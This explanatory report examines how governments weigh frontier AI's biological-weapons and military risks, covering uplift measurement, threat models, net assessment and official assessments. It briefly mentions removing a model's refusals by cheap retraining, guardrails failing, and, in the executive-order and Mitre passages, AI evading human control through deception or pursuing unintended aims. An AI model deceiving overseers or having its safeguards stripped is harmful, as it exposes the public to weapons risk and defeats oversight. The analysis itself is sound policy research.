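# How governments assess the national security risks of frontier AI: biological weapons and the military balance

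## What is being assessed, by whom and in what terms

Governments have long assessed what harm a hostile state, a terrorist group or a lone attacker might do with new technologies. Since 2023, several have set up offices to do the same for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Besides cyberattacks, officials and their advisers worry that these models could help people without scientific training make progress towards a biological weapon, and that still more general AI could shift military power between states faster than anyone had planned for. Assessing both risks involves comparison, either of how far an attacker gets with and without a model or of how one state's forces would fare against another's. Much of the disagreement arises because people use different baselines for these comparisons.

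### Models, tools and agents

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, such as writing code, summarising papers and answering questions about chemistry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by more than 100 independent experts, treats frontier AI as the particularly capable models in that class. Which models count as frontier changes over time, so every test result has to be read with its date in mind. At a Washington roundtable in June 2025, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), one participant pointed out that the research then shaping policy had come out in 2024 and had used models from 2022.

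Developers train biological design tools on biological data, such as gene or protein sequences, to predict or design molecules. DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, has predicted the three-dimensional structures of over 200 million proteins. These tools are most useful to people who already know which molecule to ask about and what to do with the result. The designs often fail, so scientists still have to test them. Several people at the roundtable said that language models lower the barriers for many users, while design tools expand what skilled users can attempt.

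Access to language models and biological tools also differs. The companies behind the leading language models mostly keep them on their own servers and can refuse or log requests. Most biological tools are open-weight, meaning their makers have published the trained parameters and anyone can run and alter the model. A survey cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards.

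The distinction between language models and biological design tools is getting harder to maintain, because a language model can now operate a design tool for its user. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, warns that the combination may produce capabilities "not readily apparent when either is evaluated in isolation". If that is right, a government that tests and clears each one separately could still miss the risk.

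The kind of help a model gives also matters. The simplest kind is answering a question. A search engine would often have turned up the same information, and an evaluator can mark the answer against an expert's. Advising somebody through a project over several weeks is much harder. The user has to describe what went wrong, the model has to find the cause from an incomplete description, and the effects of bad advice in the first week may not show until the fourth. A model that does very well in an examination could therefore still be a poor adviser to someone who does not know what to report.

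An AI agent carries out steps itself, using software or other tools with little human oversight. Success then depends less on what the user knows and more on how reliable the agent is. So a high score on written questions is direct evidence about the first kind of help, but only indirect evidence about advising or acting.

### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much better a person performs a task with a model's help than with other resources, such as the internet. Researchers measure it by giving the same task to two groups, one with a model and one with only the internet, and comparing the results.

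Suppose that 10 of 100 people succeed at a task with the internet and 15 of 100 succeed with the model. The model raises the success rate by 5 percentage points, or by a factor of 1.5. The choice between these figures matters little for an ordinary task but a great deal when success is rare. Suppose one person in 10,000 succeeds at a harder task without AI. If the ratio of 1.5 holds there, the model adds one success for every 20,000 attempts. If the gain of 5 points holds instead, about one attempt in 20 succeeds, some 500 times as many as without AI. A trial on an easier task cannot show which figure, if either, applies to the harder one.

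The ratio also leaves out how many people try. One extra success per 20,000 attempts is unlikely to occur in a decade when only a handful of groups make a serious attempt, but it becomes more likely if the model leads more people to try. Even a remote chance may be worth money and effort to reduce, given the size of the possible harm.

Small trials can miss a real effect by chance. If 10 of 100 people succeed without AI and 15 of 100 succeed with it, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 4 percentage points to a gain of about 14. A trial would need roughly 700 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 10% to 15%, and nearly 8,000 per group to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists small samples among the weaknesses of the early uplift studies.

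Definitions of uplift also use different baselines. The FedScoop news article *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* explains uplift as help beyond what the person already knows, so even a decent textbook would provide it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful capability uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. The second definition is more useful to a government deciding whether AI has changed the risk, because it excludes information the user could have found with a search.

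Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond what existing tools, publications and other models allow. If a new model gives the 1.5-fold gain described above, and an open-weight model from last year gives the same gain, the new model's uplift over the internet is still 1.5. Its marginal risk is close to zero, because a would-be attacker can already download the old one. This argument is sound, but it can miss risk that builds up over several releases. If each developer compares its model only with the last one released, five releases that each multiply success by 1.2 will together multiply it by about 2.5 without anyone having assessed the total.

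Safeguards are another reason to distinguish uplift from risk. Researchers often measure uplift with a model's refusals and filters switched off, to learn what it is capable of. The risk to the public also depends on which version people can use and how well its safeguards hold.

### From intent to attack

A threat model sets out who might do harm, by what stages, and where AI would help. For a biological attack, the broad stages after someone forms the intent are planning, obtaining materials, production and release. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, wrote in a paper for the roundtable that most non-state attempts have failed because the stages between having a plan and having a weapon are complex.

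An attacker has to get through every stage, so the effect of a model's help depends heavily on which stage it helps with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has an even chance at each of the four stages and that success at one has no bearing on the next. It gets through all four one time in 16. A model that makes planning certain to succeed doubles that to one in 8. If the chance of success at production is only one in 100, the same help with planning still doubles the group's overall chances, from one in 800 to one in 400, but 399 attempts in 400 still fail. Raising the odds of production from one in 100 to one in 10 instead would increase the group's overall chances tenfold, to one in 80. An impressive uplift result for one stage therefore means little for the risk of an attack without a threat model.

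The biologist Steph Guerra sorts AI's possible contributions somewhat differently in *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (2026), published by RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government. Guerra separates three risks: AI might lower the technical, operational or motivational barriers to acquiring a weapon, help an actor get round biosecurity controls on materials, or contribute to designs not found in nature. The controls include synthesis screening, the checks that makers of synthetic DNA and RNA run on orders and customers. Motivational barriers matter because someone who believes an AI model will help them succeed may be more willing to start, whereas most threat models take intent as given.

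Threat models also differ on who the attacker is. A non-expert, or novice, is a person without professional training in the field concerned, but each study and each company sets its own definition. An issue brief by the Frontier Model Forum describes developers as converging on "non-expert uplift" as a capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance at which they must apply stronger safeguards. Their wording still varies. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anthropic means people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, and OpenAI's equivalent also assumes some technical expertise. Google DeepMind's threshold mentions "low to medium resourced actors" and does not specify their training. A "non-expert" may therefore be a science graduate in one of these documents and someone with no laboratory experience in a trial.

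Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Biologists acquire it in wet labs, where they handle biological material in physical experiments. A novice who lacks it can follow correct written instructions and still fail, and may not be able to tell why. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that AI models can supply some kinds of tacit knowledge, for instance by helping to find out why a procedure failed. How much they can supply is one of the main points in dispute about biological risk.

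Researchers cannot directly test whether AI helps people make biological weapons. A realistic trial could break national law or the Biological Weapons Convention, and publishing the results might help an attacker. Researchers use harmless substitute tasks instead, and readers have to judge how closely these resemble real weapons work. Some of the relevant evidence, especially on how states use AI, is classified.

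### Military balance and net assessment

The military question concerns not only present models but also artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Definitions of AGI differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires human-level performance or better on "all or almost all" cognitive tasks, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* requires only that an AI can do "most cognitive work as well as humans". A system could meet the looser definition years before the stricter one, so two analysts may forecast different dates for AGI even if they agree about how the technology will develop.

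A military balance is the relative ability of states to achieve their aims by force or the threat of force. Marshall (1966), in *Problems of Estimating Military Power*, a conference paper from his time at RAND, argued that analysts can estimate a country's military power only against a particular opponent in a particular contingency. Saying that American forces are stronger than they were six years earlier means little if the opponent's forces have also grown. Even if state A can beat state B, and B can beat C, A may not be able to beat C. Distance, bases and supply lines can reverse the expected outcome of a conflict.

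Most published comparisons list soldiers, aircraft and budgets. Marshall called this an evasion of the problem, because nobody can judge the outcome from a list without also judging how the fighting would go. His example was 1940, when Germany defeated French and British forces that matched its own in numbers and equipment. Skypek (2010), in *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment*, attributes the victory to Germany's new ways of using its forces. He also imagines a country that buys combat aircraft for ten years but cannot afford precision weapons for them. When its economy grows and it buys the weapons, the balance with its neighbour shifts, although the number of aircraft stays the same. Counting still has some value. Skypek notes that the larger force has won the majority of wars between states.

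Net assessment is the discipline that grew out of these complaints. It compares rival forces as they would perform against each other, and its aim is to diagnose strengths and weaknesses on both sides without prescribing a policy. Skypek gives it four pillars:

- long-term trends, such as spending and purchases over decades
- doctrine, meaning how each side intends to fight
- asymmetries, the areas where one side has an advantage
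- scenarios, often played out as war games, that look twenty years or more ahead

Marshall worried that analysts of his day assumed both sides' military organisations would handle their forces equally well, whereas real wars are full of error, bad doctrine and plodding plans. Analysts of AI may be tempted to make the same assumption. Like a count of tanks, the number of advanced chips a state owns or its best model's lead on a test is only one input to an estimate of military power.

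Marshall directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment from 1973. In a March 2025 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office closed and its staff reassigned, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). The encyclopedia entry *Office of Net Assessment* cites an October 2025 Washington Post report that he had restored it in a downgraded form.

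### Who does the assessing

- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates the US intelligence agencies and publishes their annual threat assessment.
- The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), at the US standards institute NIST, tests AI models for risks to national security.
- The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models and researches safeguards for the British government.
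- MI5, Britain's domestic security service, assesses threats from terrorists and hostile states inside the country.
- The US Government Accountability Office audits federal programmes for Congress and reports to it on new technologies.
- RAND advises from outside and has no official authority, though its staff move in and out of government: Guerra built up the federal capacity for testing models at NIST before she joined.
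- The developers test their own models before release and decide which safeguards to apply.

CAISSI began as the US AI Safety Institute. NIST (2025) announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it took its present name in 2026. It still works on commercial systems, not only hypothetical superintelligence. In 2025 its task was to help secure "commercial AI systems", and NIST's page for the centre now says "commercial SI systems" in an otherwise almost identical sentence. The centre works through voluntary agreements with companies, leads the unclassified evaluations, and covers biological, chemical and cyber risks. It also assesses rival countries' systems and the state of international competition, so its work bears on both the biological and the military questions. It is also under orders to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of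 American technology abroad, and it is industry's main contact in government. These roles don't make its tests wrong, but they mean it is not a disinterested assessor.

The developers have the best access to their models and the most to lose from a bad result. When OpenAI treated GPT-5-Thinking as having "High" biological capability, and Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, both companies described the step as a precaution. Neither company could rule out that its model had reached the threshold, but neither had definitive evidence that it had, although their announcements are easy to misread as confirmation.

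## What official threat assessments say about AI

Officials hedge their claims about AI and weapons at least as carefully as the companies do. A warning about terrorists calls for a different response from a warning about states, and "will probably" is a much stronger claim than "could". An executive order directs agencies to act, whereas an intelligence assessment makes claims about the world, so quoting an order as if it were an assessment makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

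### From non-experts to hackers: American policy since 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The text, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), uses the term "dual-use foundation model" for the models the government was meant to watch. Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and works across a wide range of contexts. It also performs well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

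The definition lists three examples of how a model might meet it. The first is "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The others are powerful automated cyberattacks and the evasion of human control through deception. Because these are only examples, a model could meet the definition without helping non-experts. Developers later turned the idea in the first example into their "non-expert uplift" thresholds.

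The order gave no number or baseline for "substantially", so a tester could not tell whether to compare the model with the internet, a textbook or nothing at all. It also did not define a non-expert. The four verbs were joined by "or", so help with any one of them was enough. A model that made a novice better at design alone would have qualified, even if the novice still had almost no chance of producing anything.

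The order's definition also covered models with safeguards. In a commentary for CNAS (2023), a Washington defence think tank, Paul Scharre explained that this was because anyone who can retrain a model can remove its refusals, often for a few hundred dollars. That reasoning makes sense for open-weight models but is less obviously right for models that a company keeps on its own servers, unless someone steals them.

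The definition mattered less in practice than its fame suggests. According to the legislative tracker LegisTrack, companies had to tell the Commerce Department how they trained such models, who owned the weights and what their safety tests had found. Until the department set its own technical conditions, this duty applied to any model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Both thresholds were proxies that officials could check without testing the model, and neither measured what a novice could do with it.

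The order also told the Department of Homeland Security to study how people might misuse AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In its April 2024 report, the department warned that lower barriers may create new risks from actors at every skill level. It also warned that known gaps in American biological and chemical security rules, combined with wider use of AI tools, could make dangerous research outcomes, including accidents, more likely. If that is right, closing the gaps would reduce the risk however capable the models turn out to be.

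President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Six months later, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which opens by describing a race for global dominance in AI. In a passage on evaluating frontier models, the administration acknowledges that the most powerful systems may soon pose new national security risks, and names cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It also gives a military reason for testing, which is that American models lead the field, so their dangers are probably a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have. In the next passage, on biosecurity, it warns that AI could give malicious actors new ways to synthesise harmful pathogens, and it relies mainly on synthesis screening to stop them.

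Concern about biological risks therefore survived the change of government, but the reporting duty ended. The lawyer Joseph Lazzarotti notes in *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan* that the plan contains no new laws or regulatory mandates. It gives the job of evaluating frontier models to CAISI, the testing centre now called CAISSI, in partnership with the developers. The *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, urges CAISSI to start from the worst outcomes, with pandemics first, and work back to the capabilities that would make them possible. This would be better than testing whatever is easiest to score.

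Cyberattacks have since become the leading concern. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed executive order 14409, which created a category of "covered frontier models". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, explains that agencies will use classified tests of models' cyber capabilities to decide which ones belong in it. The order itself, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives that decision to the director of the National Security Agency, the electronic intelligence service. Companies that volunteer give the government 30 days to examine a model before they release it to other trusted partners.

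A model that greatly helped novice biologists but was no use to hackers would have met the 2023 definition, yet its biological capabilities would not make it a covered frontier model in 2026. CAISSI still tests for biological risk, but that risk no longer determines which models get the most senior attention. The Congressional Research Service also points out that a voluntary scheme has gaps if a major developer does not take part. Although the scheme is voluntary, the same briefing mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

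### The intelligence agencies' annual assessments

Each year the US intelligence agencies send Congress a joint, unclassified assessment of threats to the country. The 2024 and 2025 editions treat AI quite differently. In 2024 the agencies grouped AI with biotechnology as technologies that were spreading faster than companies and governments could set norms or prevent dangerous outcomes. In 2025 they concentrated on China, judging that Beijing almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030, and that China's armed forces probably planned to use large language models for deception and fake news.

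ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) discusses AI under "Technological Challenges" and chemical and biological weapons several pages later, under weapons of mass destruction, but no sentence connects the two. The agencies come closest when they write that AI "has the potential to aid in weapons and systems design", though they don't mention biology there. In the later passage, they write that advances in bioinformatics, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and genomic editing "could lead to novel biological threats". AI is not on that list, but readers can easily infer a connection because much of bioinformatics now relies on it.

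The agencies also focus on different actors from the drafters of order 14110, and they never mention a novice using a chatbot to make a biological weapon. Their passage on biological weapons is about states. China, North Korea and Russia "probably maintain" the knowledge and capability to produce and use traditional pathogens and toxins, and Iran, before the war that began in February 2026, had not given up its intention to research such agents for offensive use. On terrorism, the agencies describe the most likely attack inside the United States as one by a lone offender who draws on foreign propaganda. Their examples include a vehicle attack in New Orleans and an attempted stabbing in New Jersey.

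The 2026 assessment leaves out the risk that AI will help terrorists build biological weapons, so nobody can cite it as evidence that American intelligence expects this to happen. But the omission doesn't mean the agencies judged the risk negligible. They say that they focus on the most direct and serious threats, mainly over the next year, and they offer Congress more in a classified setting.

The assessment is more definite about AI's present military effects than its future ones. AI has "already been employed in recent conflicts to influence targeting" and to speed up decisions, which the agencies call a significant shift in the nature of modern warfare. They also write that the fundamental principles of warfare are unchanged. Both statements can be true if AI changes how armies fight but not what wins wars, though the agencies do not say this. They expect robust progress by other powers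 to challenge America's advantages and name China as the most capable competitor, but they do not mention AGI.

Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, presented the findings to the House intelligence committee on 19 March. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, Gabbard (2026) also treated AI and biological warfare separately, and she repeated the phrase about weapons design almost word for word. She used a stronger word only for cyberattacks, saying that innovation in AI "will likely accelerate" them. The stronger wording is unsurprising because she could cite a recent, documented case. In August 2025, attackers used an AI tool to extort data from government, health and emergency bodies and religious institutions. June's executive order then also gave priority to cyberattacks.

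### MI5's update

The most prominent official warning about AI and biological weapons in 2026 came from Ken McCallum, the director general of Britain's MI5, in his annual threat update on 13 October. LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* quotes both the speech and the questions after it. McCallum said his officers had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and attack methods, with AI-enabled drones a new development. He gave the greatest weight to a form of misuse that was "not yet realised", AI's potential "to change the stakes on existing or even new bioweapons".

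"Greatest weight" could mean that biological misuse is the most likely of the dangers he listed, or that it would be the worst if it happened. He gave no probability, and an official could reasonably use the phrase for the second reason alone.

He was more specific when he answered questions, and described two different risks. The first was that "comparatively low sophistication actors" may gain capability if the models' guardrails do not work as intended. He recalled that many terrorists had wanted chemical, biological or radiological weapons for 25 years and had not found them easy to get. For this risk to materialize, the safeguards have to fail and the model has to be useful to somebody with little skill. The second risk was that AI could generate pathogens nobody has seen before, though he did not name an actor who might use it to do so.

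The head of MI5 sounded more relaxed about AI in October 2025 than he did in 2026. In the 2025 update, he said that would-be terrorists were already trying AI for propaganda, weapons research and scouting targets, according to *Șeful MI5 avertizează*, a report by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 that follows CNN. He also warned against exaggeration and alarmism, and said he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios. In 2026, he told his audience that he was "not easy to alarm" and that the risks were real, according to Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026). The terrorist uses he described had changed little. His new emphasis on biology seems to come from a judgement about what the models can do, since he cited no biological plot.

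He also announced that MI5 had set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre that year. CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* quotes him as saying its purpose is to "separate the bluster from the realities". It draws on expertise from the National Crime Agency, the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises the government on cyberattacks. UA.News' *MI5 establishes AI threat assessment center in the UK*, relaying a report in Politico, adds that the centre should prevent agencies from producing conflicting assessments, and that ministers will still decide how to respond.

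This is the third such centre at MI5, after the ones for terrorism and for state threats. The terrorism centre sets the national threat level, and each level has a published definition. "Severe", for example, means that an attack is highly likely. The public would learn much more from a comparable scale for AI than from the phrase "potential to change the stakes". Such a scale would also be much harder to set, because AI-assisted biological attacks are too rare for analysts to learn from their mistakes, as they can with terrorist attacks.

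### One list for both risks

Most of these documents deal with either the lone attacker or the rival state. Jim Mitre of RAND put them together when he testified to a Senate armed services subcommittee on 25 March 2025. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, was speaking as an outside adviser and for himself; a footnote says that his opinions are not those of RAND or its sponsors. His subject was AGI, by which he meant human-level or better intelligence "across a wide variety of cognitive tasks". He thought its arrival plausible and its timing uncertain, and he named five problems it would bring:

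- Wonder weapons. AGI might suddenly give one state a decisive weapon, such as a cyber first strike so complete that the enemy cannot strike back.
- Systemic shifts. It might change what national power is made of, to the benefit of the states best placed to adopt it.
- Empowered non-experts. It might act as a "malicious mentor" that takes untrained people through the steps to a dangerous weapon.
- Artificial entities. It might become an independent actor that pursues aims its designers never intended.
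- Instability. The race to build it might make war more likely, because states act on what they believe a rival is about to gain.

Mitre used "might" in all five items and did not rank them or give any odds. He offered the list as a rubric senators could use to check whether the next National Defense Strategy had dealt with each problem. For that purpose the list only has to be complete and plausible, and it would be a mistake to read the items as forecasts. Some of them would be in tension if they were, because a wonder weapon favors whoever gets it first, while Mitre says under systemic shifts that adopting a technology has historically mattered more than inventing it.

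His third item is also less alarming about biology than its reputation suggests. His example of a dangerous weapon is computer malware. In the next sentence he mentions weapons of mass destruction and concedes that knowing how to build one is not the same as building it, but adds that AI agents may help with some of the tasks.

Listing the five problems together reveals a conflict that separate assessments hide. A government has reason to slow the release of a powerful model if it is worried about empowered non-experts, but to get the same model into its armed forces quickly if it is worried about systemic shifts. It can try to do both by giving soldiers access before the public, but rivals may then see a secret military programme, which would make the problem of instability worse.

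Congress has since ordered the Pentagon, through the defence authorisation act for 2026, to form a steering committee on AI futures by 1 April 2026. The committee's subjects include AGI and what rival states are doing to reach it, and its report is due by 31 January 2027.

### What "could" commits an analyst to

The table sets out the main claims. The last column has the words that carry the probability.

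| Document | Date | Actor feared | Claim about AI | Words of probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order 14110, Federal Register | October 2023 | Non-experts, cyber attackers, AI outside human control | Some models lower the barrier to weapons, or could after modification | None; the test is "substantially" |
| US annual threat assessment | Early 2024 | States and others | AI and biotechnology spread faster than governments can prevent dangerous outcomes | None; stated as a fact |
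| Homeland Security report | April 2024 | Actors at every level of skill | Lower barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks | "may", "could" |
| US annual threat assessment | March 2025 | China | Serves a bid for AI leadership by 2030; helps the armed forces deceive | "almost certainly", "probably" |
| Mitre's testimony | March 2025 | Rival states, non-experts, AGI itself | Creates five security problems | "might", "could" |
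| AI Action Plan, White House | July 2025 | Malicious actors, foreign adversaries | Poses new weapons risks; opens routes to harmful pathogens | "may", "could" |
| US annual threat assessment, ODNI | March 2026 | Rival states, above all China | Aids weapons design; already influences targeting | "has the potential to"; "already" |
| Gabbard's statement | March 2026 | Cyber attackers | Accelerates cyber threats | "will likely" |
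| MI5's threat update, as quoted by LBC | October 2026 | Terrorists with little skill | Gives them capability if guardrails fail; creates new pathogens | "may", "could", "not yet manifest" |

Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets writing standards for US intelligence analysts, defines "likely" and "probably" as a 55% to 80% chance and "almost certainly" as 95% to 99%. Its scale does not include "could", "may" or "potential". In a 2007 estimate of Iran's nuclear plans, US analysts explained that they used "might" or "may" when they could not assess the likelihood, usually because information was missing or fragmentary. Read that way, "AI could lead to new biological threats" means only that the probability is above zero and the analyst cannot estimate it.

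"Cannot rule out" is even easier to misread. In the 2007 estimate, it described an event that was unlikely or even remote but worth mentioning because of its consequences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses similar words about developers' precautionary safeguards of 2025, but there they mean only that tests had not settled the question, so the probability could be anywhere from remote to high. An intelligence officer who read the phrase in a company's report might well take it to mean "unlikely".

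Officials have good reason to warn that AI "could" contribute to a catastrophe before they can say that it is "likely" to. Countermeasures such as screening and vaccine production take years to build, and a government that waited for its analysts to write "likely" might start too late. But almost any technology could contribute to some catastrophe. Unless officials also estimate a rough probability, or at least say whether it is growing, nobody can use the warning to choose between funding AI safeguards and, say, hospital stockpiles.

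Such a claim is also very hard to disprove. Suppose that AI doubled the yearly chance of a biological attack from 1% to 2%. The probability of ten years without an attack would fall only from 90% to 82%, so a decade without one would be weak evidence against the claim. An attack would not settle the question either, unless investigators could show that the attacker would have failed without the model.

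Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has made a forecast that can be tested because it specifies an actor, a task and a date. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the London defence institute RUSI, reports that the centre's analysts expect that by 2028 attackers will likely use AI to exploit known weaknesses in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure. The forecast can be checked in 2028, although people may disagree about what counts as "at scale". One miss would not show that the analysts were wrong to say "likely", since the word allows for a fair chance of a miss, but a run of misses would. If they called ten unrelated events likely and no more than two happened, the chance of that result would be under 3%, even if each event's probability was at the bottom of the "likely" range.

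McCallum's first concern can be broken into parts in much the same way. Testers can find out whether guardrails hold by attacking them. Uplift trials on harmless substitute tasks can test whether low-skill actors gain from a model without guardrails. If several large trials of current models found no gain, the concern would lose most of its support, at least until the next generation of models. If they found a large gain, "could" would be too weak a word for the capability, though it might still be the right word for the chance of an attack.

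No comparable trial exists for a wonder weapon. Analysts can only check the assumptions behind the idea, such as how many months a leading country keeps a new AI capability before its rivals match it, and whether defenders with the same model fix vulnerabilities in their networks as fast as attackers find them.

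## The case that AI gives non-experts a route to biological weapons

The argument starts from how few people can make a biological weapon without AI. Scientists who handle dangerous pathogens need specialised training and must accept continuing medical surveillance before they can begin to learn the tacit skills of the work. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, these barriers have kept the number of capable people small and misuse unlikely, but public AI systems now risk turning amateurs into capable attackers.

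Very few people have ever had both the skill and the desire to cause mass death. An AI model that anyone can consult at any hour, for as long as they like, supplies part of the missing skill. This increases the number of capable people, which raises the chance that at least one of them is malicious.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30,000 people have the skill to make a biological weapon and that one person in a million wants to make one. If skill and intent are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.03, so there is about a 3% chance that at least one exists. If a model raises the number of skilled people to 3 million, the expected number rises to 3, and the chance that at least one exists rises to about 95%. The risk grows even though nobody has become more malicious and more than 99.9% of people still can't make a weapon. Evidence that the typical user gains little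 from a model therefore doesn't refute the argument, which depends on a small minority who gain a lot.

Skill and malice are probably related, though. Somebody with a doctorate in virology usually has a career to lose and colleagues who might notice something odd. If malice is ten times rarer among trained people, the expected number of dangerous experts in the example falls to 0.003 and nearly all the risk after AI comes from the newcomers, which strengthens the argument. But the traits that make a person want to kill large numbers of strangers may also make them bad at months of careful work, and it is much less clear that a model can make up for a lack of persistence.

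*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), presents a more careful version of the same idea. In its scenario, AI enables a further 10% of all science and engineering graduates to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. In a country with ten million such graduates, that would mean a million more capable people. The report estimates the risk of an attack by combining the size of this group with historical cases, expert estimates and base rates from comparable events.

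### What a mentor adds to a search engine

Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in Massachusetts, thinks a language model gives a would-be attacker more help than a search engine does. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, he contrasts typing a question and getting "all the information synthesized" with "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". Early sceptics had argued that a model could tell an attacker nothing that a search engine would not, but a non-expert may not find a public fact without knowing that it matters.

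Mitre warned the Senate of a "malicious mentor", a role a model could fill simply by being helpful to a malicious user. A mentor explains why each step is there, so the learner knows what to do when circumstances differ from the textbook. The Belfer Center at Harvard considers lower barriers the most immediate misuse risk, because today's language models and open-source biological tools can help users troubleshoot and can replace know-how that once took decades of experience to acquire.

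Mitre cautions that knowing how to build a weapon is not the same as building it, so the risk grows substantially only if more people can do the work, rather than just explain it. Mitre thinks AI agents may also increase the number who can do it, but someone would still have to do the laboratory work after an agent had searched catalogues and run software.

Many who hold this view are thinking more about the next few models than about current ones. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that if progress continues at its past rate, AI will be better than humans at "essentially everything" within a few years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and lists biological agents among the things such a system might produce. Amodei concedes that the trend may not continue. He has a commercial interest in people believing the forecast,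 but little in their believing that his product could help a terrorist.

### Brent and McKelvey's attack on tacit knowledge

Most people who doubt that novices could join the second pool cite tacit knowledge as the reason. Brent and McKelvey disagree in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper published on 31 December 2025. They argue that safety assessments that treat tacit knowledge as a barrier and rely on poor benchmarks create a false sense of security and make the use of biological weapons more likely.

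According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a review by a University of Virginia researcher, Brent and McKelvey break tacit knowledge into separate capabilities and ask whether a model could describe each one. Once somebody has put know-how into words, it is no longer tacit, and a model can pass it on. Brent and McKelvey call the describable parts of a project its "elements of success", which include obtaining materials and carrying out procedures.

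Brent and McKelvey's main historical evidence is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who killed 77 people in July 2011, eight of them with a bomb he had made himself. He had no real scientific training and learned from the internet. His notes describe how he chose between alternatives, worked around practical constraints and dealt with repeated unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey infer that persistence and accessible information can substitute for formal expertise. They argue that the operations Breivik described were easily more complex than the molecular biology and cell culture that scientists use with animal viruses, and conclude that a similar person with a good adviser could manage that laboratory work.

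They also tested three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In long dialogues they asked for guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, which they treated as a test case for other viruses. They judged the guidance accurate and concluded that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons.

That conclusion is stronger than the test can support. A good mentor must be accurate, but the dialogues had no comparison group using only the internet, so they do not measure uplift. No novice tried to carry out the instructions either. Brent is also a molecular biologist, and an expert has abilities a novice lacks, such as knowing which question to ask next and noticing when an answer is wrong.

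The developers assessed models of that generation differently from Brent and McKelvey. Anthropic determined that Claude Sonnet 3.7, the successor to one of the three, did not need its stricter safeguards. Both judgements could be right, because Brent and McKelvey asked whether a model's instructions were correct, while Anthropic's threshold is whether a model significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to get a weapon.

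If Brent and McKelvey are right, a later model that gives the same guidance as Llama 3.1 would add little risk, because anyone has been able to download Llama 3.1 since 2024. They seem to have recognized this. In the June preprint, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (2025), they called for better benchmarks but allowed that it might already be too late for them to matter. In the final version, they are a little more hopeful about benchmarks and add that broader interventions may still be needed to avoid a catastrophe.

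### Does the lesson of the bomb carry over to biology?

Breivik's case shows that someone without formal training can complete a long and difficult technical project alone, but it is much weaker evidence of how often such people succeed. Analysts know about him because he got that far, and nobody has counted the people who tried something similar and gave up or were wrong from the start. A single success is compatible with a barrier that stops 99 people in 100, and such a barrier is still very useful.

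The case also doesn't show that tacit knowledge was unnecessary. Breivik practised, made mistakes and corrected them, which is how people normally acquire it. His case suggests that a determined person can sometimes learn enough without a teacher, and he did so without a language model. If the internet of 2011 was enough for him, AI adds less for people like him than the paper's title suggests, and the risk comes mainly from less persistent people, whom a model might keep from giving up.

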